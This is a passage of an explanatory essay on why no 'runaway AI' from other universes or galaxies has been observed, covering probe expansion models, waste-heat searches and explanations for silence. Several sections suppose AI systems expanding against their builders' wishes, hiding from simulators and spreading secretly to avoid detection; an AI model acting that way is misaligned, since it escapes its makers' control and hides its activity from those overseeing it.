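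However, non-linearity could be much stronger than the experiments suggest. Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, showed that laboratory effects could almost vanish if everything we observe is a tiny part of the total quantum state, as standard inflation predicts. By the same reasoning, our branches could barely affect one another, but a branch that made up most of the total might still affect ours. They propose looking for signs of this in cosmic rays, strong gravity and the expansion of the universe. They also point out that non-linearity would let branches split a computation between them, so a runaway AI would have good reason to use it. But all the evidence so far is consistent with exactly linear quantum mechanics.

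Linear quantum mechanics does not rule out every message. Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, describes a procedure in which two versions of the same person exchange notes:

1. A person in a sealed laboratory measures a quantum particle and splits into two versions, one for each result.
2. Each version thinks of a message and writes it down.
3. An outside experimenter runs everything in the laboratory backwards except the paper. The two versions forget their messages and once again differ only in the result they saw.
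4. The experimenter swaps the two results, along with every record of them, but leaves the paper alone.
5. The experimenter runs the laboratory forwards again. Each version remembers writing her own message but finds the other's on the paper.

The experimenter never needs to know what the messages say. A toy version with six quantum bits could probably run on existing quantum computers.

The procedure would not let an AI reach us from a branch that split from ours long ago. Someone would need complete control over everything in both branches and would have to run both histories backwards. That is impossible because light that left Earth years ago carries records of those histories, and nobody can catch up with it. The experimenter must also be outside the system that has split, so nobody inside either branch could carry out the procedure alone.

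### Could an AI be simulating our universe?

An AI outside our universe would not need to travel here if it were running our universe as a simulation. Its computer would exist in its own universe, and the physical laws that seem to keep visitors out would be part of its program.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to do so, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. If one civilisation in a thousand eventually ran a million simulations of histories like ours, there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. A person picked at random from all of these histories would have about a 99.9% chance of being simulated.

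The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious and that we should reason as if we were picked at random. The measure problem also applies in an infinite multiverse, because there could be infinitely many histories of both kinds.

We can infer almost nothing from the silence about whether we are in a simulation. A simulator might leave out other civilisations to save computing power or include them for interest, and we have no idea which is more likely. In the same online discussion, a commenter suggested that AI inside a simulation might choose not to expand, to avoid overloading the system or attracting the simulators' attention. That could explain the silence only if every such AI believed it was in a simulation and was equally cautious.

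A runaway AI simulating our universe would affect everything we see but leave no recognisable trace, so no telescope could rule it out. But this is a poor explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilisations, because it would be equally consistent with a sky full of them.

### What does the silence count against?

Scharf's fourth answer, that there is no multiverse, does not follow from the absence of visitors. That absence counts against five claims taken together: that other universes exist, that runaway AI arises in enough of them, that our physical laws allow it to enter, that it reaches a typical universe like ours, and that we would notice it. At least one of these is probably false, and the claim that our laws allow it to enter has the least support.

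The more likely someone thought such visits were, the more the silence should lower their confidence in a multiverse. Suppose a person is 80% sure that a multiverse exists. If it does, they think there is a 1% chance that AI crosses between universes so often that we would certainly have noticed by now. Given the silence, they should still be about 79.8% sure of the multiverse. Had they put that chance at 90%, their confidence would fall to about 29%. Nothing known about physics justifies a figure anywhere near 90%, so the silence is a very poor reason to doubt that other universes exist, though it is a good reason to doubt that AI can travel between them.

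## How few runaway AIs would fill the visible universe?

Travel between universes may be impossible, but no known law of physics rules out travel between stars, or even between galaxies. Very few runaway AIs would be needed to fill most galaxies, which is one reason it is surprising that none has reached Earth.

### Self-replicating probes in the Milky Way

Hart's 1975 argument that ours is the first civilisation in the Galaxy relied on an estimate of travel times. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could spread through the whole Galaxy in 650,000 to two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing settlers with machines. The mathematician John von Neumann had studied machines that build copies of themselves, and Tipler imagined a space probe that would do this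 at each star it reached and send the copies on to other stars. If each probe made two copies and then stopped working, 38 rounds of copying would produce about 275 billion probes, more than one for every star in the Milky Way.

The Hart-Tipler conjecture is that these probes would be here by now if anyone in the Galaxy had ever launched one, so their absence means that nobody has, and that no other technological civilisation has ever arisen in the Galaxy. The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a civilisation that never launched probes would leave our solar system just as empty. But only the first conclusion is needed to argue that runaway AI has not spread through the Galaxy.

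In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the Columbia University astronomer David Kipping (2026) reviews the objections that Carl Sagan and William Newman raised against Tipler in 1983, and the responses to them. Sagan and Newman suggested that the probes might have bypassed our solar system on purpose because intelligence was evolving here. That would require everyone in the Galaxy to follow the same policy, even though messages take tens of thousands of years to cross it. They also suggested that some civilisations might build probes that hunt other probes, but a later study by Duncan Forgan found that such predators would not generally reduce the probe population much.

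Slow settlement would not explain the absence either. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, suppose that settlers travel four light-years at a time at a tenth of light speed and spend 1,000 years on each planet before moving on. They would still cross the Galaxy in about 26 million years. With stops of 100,000 years, they would need about 2.5 billion years, a quarter of the Galaxy's age.

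A better objection is that settlement may be patchy. When Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulated a galaxy with 200 habitable planets, even the dominant civilisations left large gaps in which small ones survived. The dominant civilisations stopped growing because their planets had used up their attempts at colonisation, had no free planets nearby, or had neighbouring planets where every colony died out.

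Geoffrey Landis explained such gaps in 1998 with percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network. Suppose each colony has some chance of settling all the neighbouring stars, and otherwise never settles any. If that chance is below a certain threshold, the expansion always dies out. If it is well above the threshold, the expansion reaches almost everywhere. Just above the threshold, the expansion can continue for ever but leaves large empty regions, and Earth might be in one of them. On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, the threshold is about 31%.

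*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) adds that some worlds are more habitable than others, which also leaves regions unsettled. Kipping thinks this matters less for machines, which don't need a habitable planet. Machines could also aim at far more than six neighbours. If each base sent probes to 1,000 stars, the expansion could continue as long as slightly more than one probe in 1,000 founded a new base. Percolation therefore explains an empty solar system well if travellers make short hops and often give up, but poorly if they can launch many probes.

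### From one planet to four billion galaxies

Tipler suggested that probes should have filled most of the universe as well, but he never published a calculation that allowed for the expansion of space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that anyone starting from Earth could still reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. Their plan has five steps:

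1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, then use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space.
2. Factories turn the material into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Although each batch takes five years and half the planet is waste, the growth is exponential. Mercury disappears in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.
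3. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Mercury contains enough material for mirrors half a millimetre thick.
4. Electromagnetic guns, powered by the swarm, fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket, which it uses only to slow down when it arrives.
5. The probe lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds another swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its new galaxy.

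Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, would weigh 30 grams. They chose this figure by comparison with living things, since the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and each can build an oak. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. The probe's speed would depend on its rocket.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
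|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Total energy, in joules | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time with 500-tonne replicators | 940 years | 11,400 years | 4,400 years |

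Armstrong and Sandberg then reversed the calculation to see how many galaxies could have sent probes here. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. The Hart-Tipler argument therefore applies to far more than the Milky Way's stars, and bad luck in one galaxy can't explain why nothing has arrived.

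Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the design's worst weak points. A fission probe must weigh about a million times as much as its 30-gram replicator to stop from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop from 80% of light speed. A dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe moving at 99% of light speed, so each galaxy needs 40 probes at that speed. They think ten times as much dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours.

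Their own formula suggests a milder problem. With ten times the dust, the most distant galaxies would indeed need about 700 trillion probes each, because the number required grows exponentially with distance. But a target 330 million light-years away, far outside the Local Group, would need only two or three. Dust might therefore force probes to travel in stages rather than confine them to nearby galaxies.

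A more serious doubt is whether probes would last long enough. At a tenth of light speed, a probe would take 40 years to travel between stars four light-years apart, but 25 million years to reach Andromeda. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can lie inert between stars, they could also do so between galaxies. That is a big extrapolation, because nobody has built a machine that works after even a thousand years. A commenter at Centauri Dreams worried that errors would also build up as probes copied copies. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan largely avoids this, because probes fired directly at distant targets could reach every star in two or three generations, whereas crossing the Milky Way in four-light-year hops would take about 25,000 generations.

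### Kipping's filling model

These calculations show how far an expansion could spread from one launch, but not how many launches would fill the universe. Kipping's June 2026 preprint calculates that number from only three inputs. The first is the spawn rate, λ, which is the number of expansion fronts that start per galaxy per billion years. An expansion front is the moving boundary of the region that an AI or civilisation has taken over. The other inputs are the speed of the fronts, u, and the earliest time they can start.

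A galaxy in the model changes permanently when a front starts there or arrives from outside, and it then sends out a spherical front of its own. Kipping calls this an "infection", in a purely mathematical sense. He assumes only that observers like us no longer arise in changed galaxies, and nothing about what those galaxies look like, so the model also covers AI that expands unseen. The model treats the takeover of a single galaxy as instantaneous. This is a reasonable simplification, since the physicist Jay Olson, in *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, estimates that fast probes would fill the Milky Way in less than a million years.

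The fraction of galaxies that the fronts have filled by now depends on a single number, X, the average number of fronts that should have reached a given galaxy. If fronts start at random and independently, the chance that none has arrived is exp(−X), so the filled fraction is

f = 1 − exp(−X).

If an average of one front reaches each galaxy (X = 1), about 37% of galaxies remain untouched, because several fronts reach some galaxies while none reach others. Half the galaxies are full when X is 0.69, and 99.9% are full when X is 6.9.

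To find X, choose a galaxy and a starting time in the past. A front that began at that time can have arrived by now only if it began close enough, which means inside a sphere whose radius is the distance a front has covered since. The volume of the sphere, multiplied by the number of galaxies per unit volume, n, and by the spawn rate, gives the expected number of such fronts per billion years. Adding these up over all possible starting times gives nearly the whole of X:

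X = λT + (4π/3) n λ ∫ R³ dt′

Here T is the time since fronts could first start, and R is the distance that a front starting at time t′ has covered by today. The first term, λT, is the chance that the galaxy produced a front itself. It hardly matters unless the fronts are extremely slow. The formula also counts fronts that start in regions an earlier front has already filled. This doesn't change the result, because all fronts move at the same speed, so a later one can never overtake an earlier one.

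Kipping chose two starting times, 4.5 billion and 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. The later time is based on the oldest rocky planets with a well-measured age, which orbit the star Kepler-444 and formed about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. To that he added the 4.5 billion years that Earth needed to produce a technological species. He finds the earlier time more realistic because Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the first rocky planets and Earth is unlikely to be the planet where such a species evolved fastest.

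The table shows how many galaxies must have produced a front at some point for half of all galaxies to be full today. The last column applies his results to the visible universe, which contains about 130 billion galaxies at the density he uses.

| Front speed | Earliest start | Galaxies that produced a front | Number in the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 240,000 | about 540,000 |
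| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 1 million | about 130,000 |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 1 billion | about 130 |

A galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so the last row corresponds to one star in 10²⁰.

If half of all galaxies were filled, it would not be surprising to find ours untouched, since it would have an even chance of being so. Kipping replies that the filled share changes sharply with the spawn rate around that halfway point. A spawn rate ten times lower would fill only about 7% of galaxies, and one ten times higher would fill 99.9%. Since our guesses about the spawn rate range over far more than a factor of 100, we would need some luck to live in a universe that is neither nearly empty nor nearly full.

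The tipping point is less sharp in time, however. If space were not expanding, a universe that took 9.3 billion years to become half full would take about seven billion more to become 99.9% full. Fronts moving at a tenth of light speed could therefore take billions of years to reach many galaxies.

The results set a rough upper limit on the spawn rate. If fronts move at a tenth of light speed and could start early, and more than about one galaxy in 100,000 had produced a front, at most about one galaxy in a thousand would still be untouched. This assumes that our galaxy is typical, which may be wrong if observers can exist only in untouched galaxies, and Kipping finds that SSA and SIA lead to different conclusions. He calls the spawn rate "enigmatically" fine-tuned because it must be so small, but the evidence sets only an upper limit, and a rate of zero would fit it just as well. A rate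 that depends on several unlikely steps in a row could easily be that low without any tuning.

### Why the size of the early universe matters

The sum is easiest to follow in a universe that doesn't expand, where Kipping's formula for fronts from other galaxies becomes

X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴.

For the slow fronts with an early start, n is 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years), λ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years, and T is 9.3 billion years. A tenth of the speed of light is about 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years.

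At 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years for 9.3 billion years, the oldest fronts would now have a radius of about 285 megaparsecs. A sphere of that size contains about 970,000 galaxies, and each had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a front during that time. If every front had started at the beginning, we would expect about one to have reached us. Most started later and covered less ground, which divides the expected number by four. X is therefore about 0.25, and fronts would have reached about 22% of galaxies.

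The full model gives 0.69 for the same inputs because galaxies used to be closer together. When the universe was 4.5 billion years old, the distances between them were about 41% of what they are now. A front that crossed a million light-years at that time passed galaxies that are now spread over 2.4 million light-years. The oldest fronts therefore have a radius of about 425 megaparsecs in today's distances instead of 285, and contain more than three times as many galaxies. The expansion of space will, however, hinder fronts in the future.

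Because of the T⁴ in the formula, early fronts do nearly all the filling. In the static example, those that start in the first half of the 9.3 billion years contribute 15/16 of X. This is the best reason to doubt Kipping's numbers, because he assumes a constant spawn rate from the moment fronts became possible. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to Armstrong and Sandberg that advanced life may appear at a steeply rising rate, with almost none at first. If no fronts had started in the first half of the period, they would have to start at 16 times the rate in the second half to fill the same share of galaxies.

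Speed matters almost as much, because X depends on u³. At 1% of the speed of light, the required number rises a thousandfold, to about one runaway AI per 1,000 galaxies. With about 100 billion stars in each galaxy, that is still only about one per 100 trillion stars. Long stops to build new probes have the same effect as slower travel.

### Olson's earlier model

Kipping's model simplifies one from Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In Olson's model, expanding civilisations fill space like bubbles in boiling water, appearing at random, growing and merging. He borrowed the equations that cosmologists use for a similar process in the early universe, and assumed that technology reaches its limits very soon after an intelligence explosion. He gave runaway AI as one possible cause of expansion, because a self-improving system with a crude goal, switched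 on without enough safeguards, might not stop at the edge of its home galaxy.

In another objection from the 1980s, Sagan and Newman argued that sensible builders would never launch a probe that copied itself until it had used up everything. Olson replied that builders could give their probes better instructions. The objection doesn't rule out runaway AI in any case, because such an AI may not be doing what its builders wanted.

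In Olson's model, the spawn rate changes over time. Fronts start in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, so none start in the first 4.5 billion years of the universe and very few start before about 7.5 billion years. Olson also allowed for a delay between the arrival of the first probes and the takeover of the matter around them.

In his main example, fronts move at half the speed of light, the delay is 100 million years, and one front starts every billion years in a cube of space about 4.6 billion light-years wide. At Kipping's density of galaxies, that cube contains about 29 million. Fronts would have filled about 88% of the universe by now.

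For the same speed and rate, Kipping's late-start model gives about 99%. The gap is probably mostly because starts build up more slowly in Olson's model. The two models share the same geometry, so they are not independent, but their agreement suggests that the details of when planets form don't change the basic result.

Olson also considered competition between fast and slow expanders. How much of the universe they fill depends on their spawn rate times the cube of their speed, so expanders that move 50 times faster can be 125,000 times rarer and fill just as much. If most runaway AIs expanded slowly and a very few expanded at half the speed of light, those few could still fill much of the universe.

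### When is one exception enough?

Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that an advanced civilisation would have no reason to launch such probes, because they would bring no return to anyone who paid for them. The usual reply is that it would take only one civilisation to launch them anyway. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an explanation based on motives has to cover every civilisation and every group within it, including people who want to escape the others. A civilisation might also expand just to stop another from doing so first.

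The reply is sometimes overstated. Centauri Dreams concludes from Kipping's figures that all civilisations except one in 100 quintillion could decide against building probes, but his figure is one *star* in 100 quintillion, and most stars may have no civilisation. If one star in a trillion had produced a civilisation, and one in 100,000 of those civilisations had launched a front, half the galaxies would be full, assuming slow fronts and an early start. If only one star in 10¹⁸ had produced a civilisation, fronts from all of them would have filled only about 7% of galaxies.

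One exception is enough to fill the visible universe only if civilisations can differ in whatever holds them back. They can differ in their motives, their politics and their luck with dangerous technology, so if there are many civilisations, none of these is likely to stop them all. But the laws of physics are the same for every civilisation, so if no machine can survive millions of years between galaxies and still build a copy of itself, no runaway AI can spread from one galaxy to another, however many there are. That limit would not explain why none has spread from a star in our own galaxy, where most journeys are at least many thousands of times shorter and some are millions of times shorter.

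## Have searches ruled out runaway AI, or could it be hidden?

If a few runaway AIs would be enough to fill most galaxies, astronomers should be able to check whether they have. The best sign to look for is heat, because an AI that used energy on a huge scale would find its heat very hard to hide.

### Why runaway AI should give off heat

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and it fails if the heat can't escape. In space, the only lasting way for machinery to lose heat is to radiate it. If a runaway AI built a Dyson swarm around a star and used all the star's power, the swarm would give off about as much energy as the star, but as infrared radiation instead of visible light, because it would be much cooler. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this radiation. Astronomers call such a swarm, or a solid shell around a star, a Dyson sphere.

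A complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would receive 1,361 watts per square metre and have to radiate the same amount from its outer side. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The shell would therefore settle at about 394 kelvins, or 121°C. Its glow would peak at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, whereas sunlight peaks at about 0.5 micrometres.

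A bigger shell would be cooler. At 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, its temperature would fall to 39 kelvins, but it would need 10,000 times as much material. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) therefore expects galaxy-scale engineering to run at a few hundred kelvins.

An AI could avoid some of this heat by storing energy or beaming it away. Dust is a bigger problem for astronomers because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared, so a dusty galaxy can look much like an industrial one.

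### Searches of whole galaxies

The best-known search is G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), which used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies that looked larger than points in these data and worked out the maximum share of each galaxy's starlight that machinery could be turning into heat. That maximum was never more than 85%, and it was above 50% for only 50 galaxies.

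Those 50 are not good candidates. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) explains that ordinary galaxies with a lot of dust, rapid star formation or an active central black hole can be just as bright in the mid-infrared, so the survey could not set a lower threshold. The survey excludes AI that has enclosed nearly every star in a surveyed galaxy, but an AI that used a quarter of the starlight could be mistaken for dust.

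In 2016, Brian Lacki searched for much colder machinery using a catalogue from the Planck satellite, which observed at longer wavelengths. He found no completely enclosed galaxies among about three million. For galaxies like the Milky Way, the search reached out to 2.3 billion light-years. He concluded that civilisations using the power of a whole galaxy effectively do not exist in the observable universe. That goes too far, because his search could detect only galaxies that were completely enclosed and very cold.

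Astronomers can also look for missing starlight. The faster a spiral galaxy rotates, the brighter it usually is, so a galaxy in which AI had covered many of the stars would be too dim for its speed. This test works however cold the machinery is. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) review the searches for dim galaxies and for waste heat and report that none has produced a promising candidate. They suggest that civilisations with this much power may gather in one place instead of spreading out, but the results would be the same if no such civilisations existed.

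*WISE/CatWISE Constraints* uses a standard rule to set an upper limit on the share of altered galaxies when a search finds none. If that share is f, the chance of finding none among N galaxies is (1 − f)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, so if the search would have detected every altered galaxy, the share is below 3/N with 95% confidence. For 100,000 galaxies, the limit is 3 in 100,000.

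The rule treats each galaxy as a separate test, but runaway AI that spread between galaxies would alter millions of neighbours together. In Kipping's model, the oldest fronts moving at a tenth of light speed would each enclose about three million galaxies, as many as Lacki's whole sample. Vidal and colleagues cite Olson's estimate that one expanding civilisation would cover 0.1% to 1% of the sky, a patch more than ten times as wide as the full Moon. The empty searches are therefore evidence about a few large regions rather than millions of separate galaxies. Even so, if AI spreading at a tenth of light speed had filled half the universe and enclosed nearly every star there, it would be surprising to see none of it within two billion light-years.

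Very fast fronts are harder to rule out because they follow closely behind their own light. If we ignore the expansion of space, a front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at a tenth of the speed of light is visible for nine billion years before it arrives. At half the speed of light, the warning time is one billion years, and at 99% it is about ten million. Astronomers could easily see nothing even if a very fast front were on its way.

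### Searches for Dyson spheres around single stars

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches the Milky Way for partial Dyson spheres, which are stars partly covered by machinery. Its first paper, in 2022, set upper limits on how common they are. Of about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years, at most about 2 in 100,000 could be 90% covered by machinery at 300 kelvins. The limit for 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years was weaker, at 8 in 10,000, because the infrared telescope WISE detects distant objects less well and natural sources are more easily confused with Dyson spheres. That limit would allow about 230,000 Dyson spheres among those stars.

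The project then looked for individual candidates. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined visible, near-infrared and mid-infrared measurements of five million stars. They compared each star with models in which machinery at 100 to 700 kelvins blocks between 10% and 90% of its light. Seven stars remained after they removed those with blurred images, surrounding dust clouds and other obvious problems. All seven are M dwarfs, small, dim, red stars that seldom have warm discs of dust.

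A background galaxy could explain the extra infrared instead. WISE's images are not sharp enough to separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). M dwarfs are usually faint at radio wavelengths, but galaxies with active black holes can be bright, so *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) checked the seven stars against existing radio surveys. It found radio sources near three of them, 0.4 arcseconds from candidate B and about 5 arcseconds from A and G.

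*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) used a different method to check nine candidates, including three not in the original list. It compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared glow and searched older, sharper images for other objects. Candidates B and C have clear contamination, A probably does, and E, F, H and J show weaker signs of it. The contamination probably comes from hot galaxies hidden by dust. Candidates D and I have no obvious contamination. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, have also observed two of the project's candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are far sharper than those of WISE. So far, nobody has shown that any candidate is artificial.

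Even if D and I were artificial, two partial Dyson spheres among millions of stars would suggest a civilisation that builds on a large scale but rarely spreads, rather than an AI that takes over every star it reaches.

### How much energy could an AI use without being noticed?

All of these thresholds are very high by human standards. One per cent of the Sun's output is nearly 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses. A runaway AI could take that much from every star in a galaxy, and none of these searches would detect it.

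A runaway AI could also concentrate its industry in one place. According to Vidal and colleagues, a swarm of collectors around the black hole at a galaxy's centre could supply as much energy as swarms surrounding 10% of the galaxy's stars. That amount of energy is well below G-HAT's threshold, although the black hole swarm would produce waste heat too.

Hiding the use of a whole galaxy's light would be much harder. Osmanov (2025), in *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies*, considers structures built far from a galaxy's centre, where their radiation becomes indistinguishable from the cosmic microwave background. But cold surfaces radiate very weakly. To radiate away the energy of 30 billion Suns at 3 kelvins, just above the background's 2.7, a shell would need a radius of about 80,000 light-years. At one gram per square metre, it would weigh as much as four billion Suns,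 which is probably more than all the Milky Way's elements heavier than helium combined.

### Quiet expansion

Runaway AI might spread widely but use little energy in each place. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that advanced AI would probably expand this way. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from AI that can run, repair and extend an industry in space with little help from its makers. Such an AI could then send backups of itself and its knowledge to other stars using few resources.

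Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², or 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. One square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would gather that in about nine hours. Slowing the probe down would add a great deal to this figure, but the total would still be trivial for an AI with industry in space. If it launched one probe a year, then in 10,000 years it could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

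These probes would be hard to see because they would be small, mostly dormant and rarely in contact with each other. Ivliev thinks an AI would limit their copying because uncontrolled replication is dangerous, and that it might avoid planets with life. Galaxy surveys could not detect such probes.

He reduces the case for sending probes to the condition pV > c, where p is the chance that a local disaster destroys a civilisation with no backups, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. Because c is tiny, even a small p should be enough. But the condition leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed if it stays at home, and a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed by distant copies that develop goals of their own if it sends probes. It would be safer not sending them, however little they cost.

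Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation capable of sending probes arose close enough to reach us, since otherwise its probes should be here. This fits badly with the other half of his argument, that the probes would be small and inactive, because failing to find such probes is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the solar system contains a probe, and that existing searches had a 1% chance of finding it if it were there. After those searches find nothing, the probability that it is here falls only to about 49.7%.

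### Would AI lose interest in expanding?

In other explanations, advanced AI hardly expands at all. As Ivliev reports, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI. If people want to spread across the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would see little point in it.

Popov's argument may be right about flags and heroic voyages, but rationality does not determine an AI's goals. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a rational reason to turn other planets into computers. So would an AI with almost any goal that it could serve better with more energy and matter. The argument also assumes that AI still weighs its makers' reasons for expanding, which runaway AI may not do.

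The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio give a different reason to expect peaceful machines. Natural selection favoured both intelligence and aggression in our ancestors, but machines that design their successors need not inherit that aggression and might prefer thinking to conquest.

However, selection would return as soon as some machines copied themselves more than others. If a million AIs never made copies and one doubled its numbers every 1,000 years, its copies would outnumber all the others after 20,000 years. They wouldn't need to be aggressive, because most planets and stars would be unclaimed. Rees and Livio's argument shows that machines need not be expansionist, but it doesn't show that none would be.

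John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, holds that advanced civilisations turn inwards. Technology keeps doing more in less space and with less energy, and Smart expects this to continue until civilisations live in extremely dense computers, perhaps close to black holes, and in effect leave our universe. Speed is a sound physical reason for a mind to be compact. Signals take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so an AI spread across it could not think as a single mind on any useful timescale.

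Transcension explains why an AI's activity might be centred in a small space, but not why nothing would ever leave it. Compact minds could still have a use for distant resources. On Earth, data centres have grown even though computer chips have become far more efficient. Ivliev adds that a dense computer in one place is vulnerable to a local disaster, so even an AI that put almost everything into it could benefit from a few backups elsewhere.

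### Is AI waiting for a colder universe?

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations are asleep. Their aestivation hypothesis takes its name from animals that lie dormant through hot summers, and it rests on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least

E = kT ln 2

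joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of bits a computer can erase with the same energy.

The universe is cooling as it expands. In more than a trillion years, the background temperature will approach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, compared with 2.7 today. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could perform about 10³⁰ times as much computation of this kind. If it cared mainly about computing, it would have an enormous incentive to wait.

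Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by dumping heat into the cosmic background. A computer with a million blank memory cells can also move a million unwanted bits into them, using up one cell per bit whatever the temperature. Today's universe contains vast amounts of matter and energy that can serve as the blank cells because they have not yet reached maximum disorder. An AI could use these reserves now and get as much computation from them as it would by waiting.

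This removes the main reason to sleep. Even if waiting were worthwhile, an AI would have urgent work to do before sleeping. Stars are burning fuel that it could save for later, and the expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of its reach. It would also need to protect its stores from any AI that stayed awake. A patient AI that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore be very active today.

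### Does every AI have to stay quiet?

Armstrong and Sandberg's objection to explanations based on motives applies to all of these, because each has to hold for almost every runaway AI for billions of years. Astronomers call the assumption that all advanced civilisations would behave alike the "monocultural fallacy".

The chance that every AI stays quiet falls quickly as the number of AIs grows. If each has a 99% chance of staying quiet and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for ten AIs, 37% for 100, and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The chance also falls over time. An AI with a 99.9% chance of staying quiet through each million years has only a 37% chance of staying quiet for a billion.

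The objection is weaker against an explanation that gives every AI the same reason to stay quiet. In transcension and aestivation, that reason comes from physics, so the physics would have to be right and matter to AIs with very different goals. The objection is also weak if there have been only two or three runaway AIs, but then whatever made them so rare would explain most of the silence.

Fear might keep AIs quiet even without an agreement between them. Vidal and colleagues describe the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, in which each civilisation hides because a stronger one might destroy it, and attacks any other that reveals itself. But fear of attack is also a reason for an AI to spread secretly, so that no single strike could destroy all of it. And life has visibly altered the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, so any AI that wanted to eliminate future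 rivals has had plenty of time to find us.

Another reply is that one early AI could keep all the others quiet. It would spread small probes throughout the Galaxy and stop any later AI that began to build on a large scale. Then only this AI would need a lasting preference for quiet.

Within one galaxy, this is possible if runaway AIs are fairly rare. At 1% of light speed, probes would take about ten million years to cross the Milky Way. If nine AIs started at random times over five billion years, the first would lead the second by 500 million years on average. With 999 AIs, the average lead would be only five million years, so a rival could start on the far side of the galaxy before the first AI's probes got there.

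The idea works much less well for the rest of the universe. An AI confined to the Milky Way could not silence the millions of other galaxies that astronomers have searched. To do that, an AI would have to reach them before any rival and keep the same policy everywhere, even though its orders could take a billion years or more to arrive. Every copy would also have to leave almost all the starlight unused for that long. This requires a very expansionist AI with an extraordinary commitment to leaving no trace, and there is no evidence of one.

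### Could quiet probes already be here?

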